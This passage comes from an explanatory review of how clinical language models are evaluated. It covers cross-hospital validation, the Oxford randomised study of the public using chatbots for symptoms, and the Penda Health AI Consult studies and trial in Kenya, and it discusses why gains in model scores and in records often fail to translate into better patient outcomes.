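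The labels were also made differently. In Bern, two doctors read and labelled each record and a third settled their disagreements, while the Boston labels came from billing codes. If the hospital had billed for high cholesterol but the summary never mentioned it, the model's recall would be marked down for missing a condition it could not have found. Some of the four-point fall may therefore come from errors in the labels, and some may be chance, since the Bern test set included only three patients labelled with type 2 diabetes.

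### When an untuned model also falls

In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted patients' online messages to a hospital in Guangdong, China, into eight kinds of request, such as renewing a prescription or explaining a test result. They tuned MacBERT, a model with only 100 million parameters, on messages that two people had labelled. They then applied the tuned model unchanged to 497 messages from Haodf, a national consultation website. They also ran two larger models on the same tests without tuning them. The scores are weighted F1, which gives common kinds of request more weight.

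| Model | Guangdong hospital | National website | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, tuned in Guangdong | 0.680 | 0.582 | −9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general, untuned | 0.585 | 0.389 | −19.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, medical, untuned | 0.595 | 0.390 | −20.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives HuatuoGPT-II's second score as 0.190, but the confidence interval in the results fits 0.390.)

The two larger models' scores can't have fallen because they fitted the Guangdong hospital too closely, since neither had trained on its messages. The test must have become harder for them, which can happen when the mix of requests changes. MacBERT recognised 169 of 180 prescription renewals, or 94%, but recognised follow-up questions after a diagnosis poorly. Suppose a model gets 94% of renewals and 40% of follow-up questions right. If a hospital receives equal numbers of each, the model is right 67% of the time.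 If a tenth of the messages are renewals and the rest are follow-up questions, the same model is right 45% of the time. Haodf's users do ask for first consultations more often and for help with long-term illness less often.

A new site can also lack information that a model needs. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* tested Cedar, an untuned LLM system for children with diabetes, unchanged on adult records from Boston. The researchers could not give it a 30-day history for each patient, because only 2,418 admissions in the database had enough test results over three consecutive 30-day periods. No method predicted readmission well on the Boston data, including models trained on it.

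An untuned model's drop in score is therefore a useful control. If Xu and colleagues had tested only MacBERT, its 10-point loss would have seemed to result from training at a single hospital. Since the untuned models lost twice as much, harder messages may explain much or all of MacBERT's loss. Its training probably helped on the new site, because it had learned how the researchers distinguished, for example, follow-up from rehabilitation, and they applied the same distinctions on Haodf. Xu and colleagues accept that tuning the larger models might have narrowed the gap.

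### Free-text answers at more than one hospital

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the tests above to showing whether a model can carry out a doctor's written request at a new hospital. It tests ConfiDx, a group of 70-billion-parameter models. Each model reads a note, names and explains a diagnosis, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the model explains what makes the diagnosis uncertain. The team tuned the models on 17,057 Boston notes and tested them on other Boston notes and on 908 notes from the University of Minnesota.

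The tuned models' accuracy at recognising uncertain cases fell from between 59% and 66% in Boston to an average of 50% in Minnesota. Their accuracy at explaining the uncertainty fell from between 21% and 25% to an average of 16%. In Minnesota, their diagnostic accuracy was still 16 to 19 points higher than that of the same models without tuning, so a good part of what they had learned carried over. The Minnesota notes were shorter, averaging 955 words against 1,640 in Boston, which may have left less evidence to explain.

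Clinicians rated some of the Boston explanations for correctness and completeness, but the main Minnesota results are automatic scores, including BERTScore, which agreed only moderately with clinicians' judgements in MedAlign. ConfiDx also performs only one fixed task, whereas a test of clinical instruction-following across hospitals would need many different requests at every site, such as "list her current medicines" or "answer in two sentences".

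Privacy is the main obstacle to testing hospital models on notes from other hospitals. NYU cannot release the notes behind ReMedE, and Zhou and colleagues tested commercial models on published case reports because those models generally can't process private notes. Jiang and colleagues warn that a language model may be able to identify patients even after their names are removed. Researchers therefore often use MIMIC, a set of records from one Boston hospital that is available under a standard agreement. It supplied the outside test data for Lang1, the Bern model and Cedar, and the training notes for ConfiDx. Good results in all of these studies would still be little evidence of how the models perform at hospitals unlike the one in Boston.

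Reference answers are harder to share between hospitals than outcome labels such as death, which mean the same thing everywhere, because the best answer to a question about antibiotics can depend on local resistance, the drugs in the pharmacy and the hospital's own guideline. Clinicians at each site would have to read the records and write the answers, which in MedAlign could take half an hour for a single question.

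The raters would also differ. If Boston doctors accept 70% of a model's answers about Boston patients and Minnesota doctors accept 60% about theirs, the model may be worse in Minnesota or the Minnesota doctors may be stricter. Both groups could rate some of the same answers to check, but to do this properly they would have to read the records of each other's patients. They could instead use a smaller set of records that are invented or shared with the patients' full consent. This could show how strict each group is, though it would be less realistic.

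Jiang and colleagues plan to let trusted researchers submit a model to ReMedE for the prediction tasks and receive its scores without seeing any notes. A hospital could test free-text answers in the same way, but it would have to pay its own clinicians to grade them.

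## Studies of patients and clinicians using the models

To measure how using a model changes people's decisions or health, researchers need real users and a comparison group that works without the model. Grading the model's answers, at one hospital or several, isn't enough, because the effect of an answer also depends on what the user knows and does. In the invented warfarin case, a perfect answer has no effect if the doctor already knew about the interaction, and a dangerous one does no harm if the doctor spots the mistake.

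### Members of the public with a chatbot

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a study of this kind with 1,298 people in Britain. It was first released in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the relevant conditions and the right level of care for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out, and it hurts him to look down. The scenario also includes a misleading detail, that he has just finished some stressful exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and should go straight to an emergency department.

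The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants then said what condition they suspected and chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly, and used another language model to simulate the patient.

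| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | not given |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| People without one (control group) | 47.0% | about 43% |

The scores for single models come from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and the score for simulated patients comes from VentureBeat. The rest come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

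People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than people without one, but the two groups did equally well at choosing the level of care. That choice matters more for safety because it decides whether a patient reaches a hospital. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong level of care, but so did more than half of the control group.

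The models' own advice on where to seek care was also much less accurate than their diagnoses. Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but recommended the right level of care less than half the time. If every participant had received and followed the advice that the models gave on the full scenarios, about 56% would have chosen correctly, only 13 percentage points more than actually did.

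### Where the information was lost

GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition for 94.7% of the scenarios when given their full text, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of participants then named a relevant condition. The success rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points by the time GPT-4o replied, and by at least 31 more between its replies and the participants' final answers.

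Some participants left out facts the model needed. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

The models also made mistakes. A participant with the student's scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). It treated nearly identical symptoms from another participant as an emergency. The first participant didn't mention that the headache had started suddenly, the classic sign of a bleed, but those three symptoms together warrant urgent care.

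Participants also had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and participants named about 1.33, of which only around a third were correct. Someone who reads that a headache could be a migraine or a bleed has little basis for choosing between them. Part of the drop in accuracy between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers comes from the scoring, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

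The researchers read only 30 of the conversations closely (Nature Asia, 2026). Thirty conversations are enough to show that these failures occur, but not how much each contributed.

### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on MedQA questions with the results of people using the models. The MedQA score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%. MedQA questions can't show whether a user would leave out important facts or misunderstand the answer, because the examiner has already selected the facts and a program marks the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the missing first stage, when a patient has a complaint but doesn't know which details matter. Tests skip this stage because they start from a finished case.

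Simulated patients, played by a model, did far better than real people, even though they too had to hold a conversation. The researchers told the model to use lay language, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge. It probably did better because it passed on more of the scenario and missed less of each reply. A developer who relied on this simulation would have expected chatbot users to beat the control group by about 14 percentage points (60.7% against 47.0%), but real users did worse than the control group by at least 12 points.

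Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, objects that the models' scores "alone" are somewhat misleading because experienced people probably wrote the queries. This is a fair criticism of the 95% figure, which is best read as a measure of what a model can do with a complete, well-organised account. It doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a chatbot. Participants were only acting out an illness, but this doesn't affect the comparison either, because the control group did the same. A more serious limit is that participants used the models without the instructions that a finished product such as ChatGPT gives its model, which could make the model ask more questions.

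### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models. One of the study's authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But the evidence on newer models is disputed, and much of it involves no patients.

One widely reported test found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recounts the reply from a member of OpenAI's health team, who said that the test had made the model pick an option after a single message and that roughly 85% of the underestimates came from one scenario. When OpenAI let the model answer freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Asking is better than guessing, but it helps only if the patient then supplies the right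 facts, which OpenAI's rerun did not test. Kucharski also cites researchers at Macquarie University, whose results suggest that the rate of underestimates depends heavily on the test's format.

A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats. With only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, and patients using the chatbot at home would have no physician watching.

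None of this evidence compares people who have a newer model with people who don't, so it doesn't show whether the Oxford result still holds. A model that asks better questions should miss less information at the start of a conversation, but the user still has to recognise which part of the reply to act on.

### Clinicians with an assistant in Kenya

Results might be better when the user is a clinician, who knows which findings matter and can reject bad advice. The most extensive evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship but is not a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes.

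In the first version, officers had to request advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 visits (99%), but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In at least 101 visits, then, advice that agreed with the guidelines could still have harmed the patient. Officers' final notes included 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations. In 118 visits, changes made after the advice fully removed a risk present in the officer's first notes.

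Penda's quality team had earlier checked 100 cases from the tool's first version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.03%. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably judged harm differently, unless the tool had become worse in between.

The second version runs in the background. Each time an officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o returns a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer must acknowledge a red one before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated visits from the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Seven of the study's authors work for OpenAI.

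Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that officers without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 55%. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with the tool. That difference could easily be due to chance. Many common illnesses clear up whatever the treatment, and some of the errors must have been minor. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that the high baseline error rate and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

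The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. The tool reminds officers to record missing details, and the raters saw only the record, so they couldn't tell a better consultation from a better-written note. Model graders' ratings showed larger improvements than physicians' ratings did. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 was the grader and 13% when physicians were.

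### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the second version at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians decided which reported events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

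| Outcome | Where the evidence came from | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of diagnosis, notes and treatment plan | Physicians reading 2,000 records | Odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high | (comparison group) |
| Antibiotics for patients with a fever | Prescriptions | 76% | 79% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Calls to patients, then physicians' verdicts | 2.2% | 2.0% |
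| Hospital admission or death | Follow-up of patients | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Satisfaction (median score) | Interviews with patients | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The records improved clearly, but the trial found no significant difference in any patient outcome it measured. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that took part, used the result from the records as the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

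After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Without adjustment, the odds were about 8% higher. Adjusting was reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it because the two groups were very uneven in size within clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

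The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The two-week follow-up could also miss benefits that take longer to appear. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, but a baby with a missed defect might get through 14 days without a treatment failure. A single case can't show how often AI Consult helps in this way.

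Officers' use of the advice may also have limited the effect. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%.

### When the judge has met the patient

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, helps to explain why records can improve when patients' results don't. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers examine 660 patients, write a care plan and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (An error in the record system spoiled the blinding at first, so the ratings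 cover 491 visits.)

Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. A reader can judge whether a plan fits the symptoms in the notes, but neither the reader nor the model can tell whether the health worker overlooked a symptom. The chatbots in the Oxford study had a similar problem when participants left facts out. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information wasn't the whole problem.

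The health workers didn't filter the advice well either. They followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

Physicians can be wrong too, so the researchers also tested patients for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia. After the model's feedback, health workers dropped malaria tests for some patients who didn't have malaria, but added tests for the other two conditions for some patients who didn't have them. The share of real cases they detected did not rise significantly. Every patient received the physician's treatment, so the study can't show how the revised plans would have affected patients' health.
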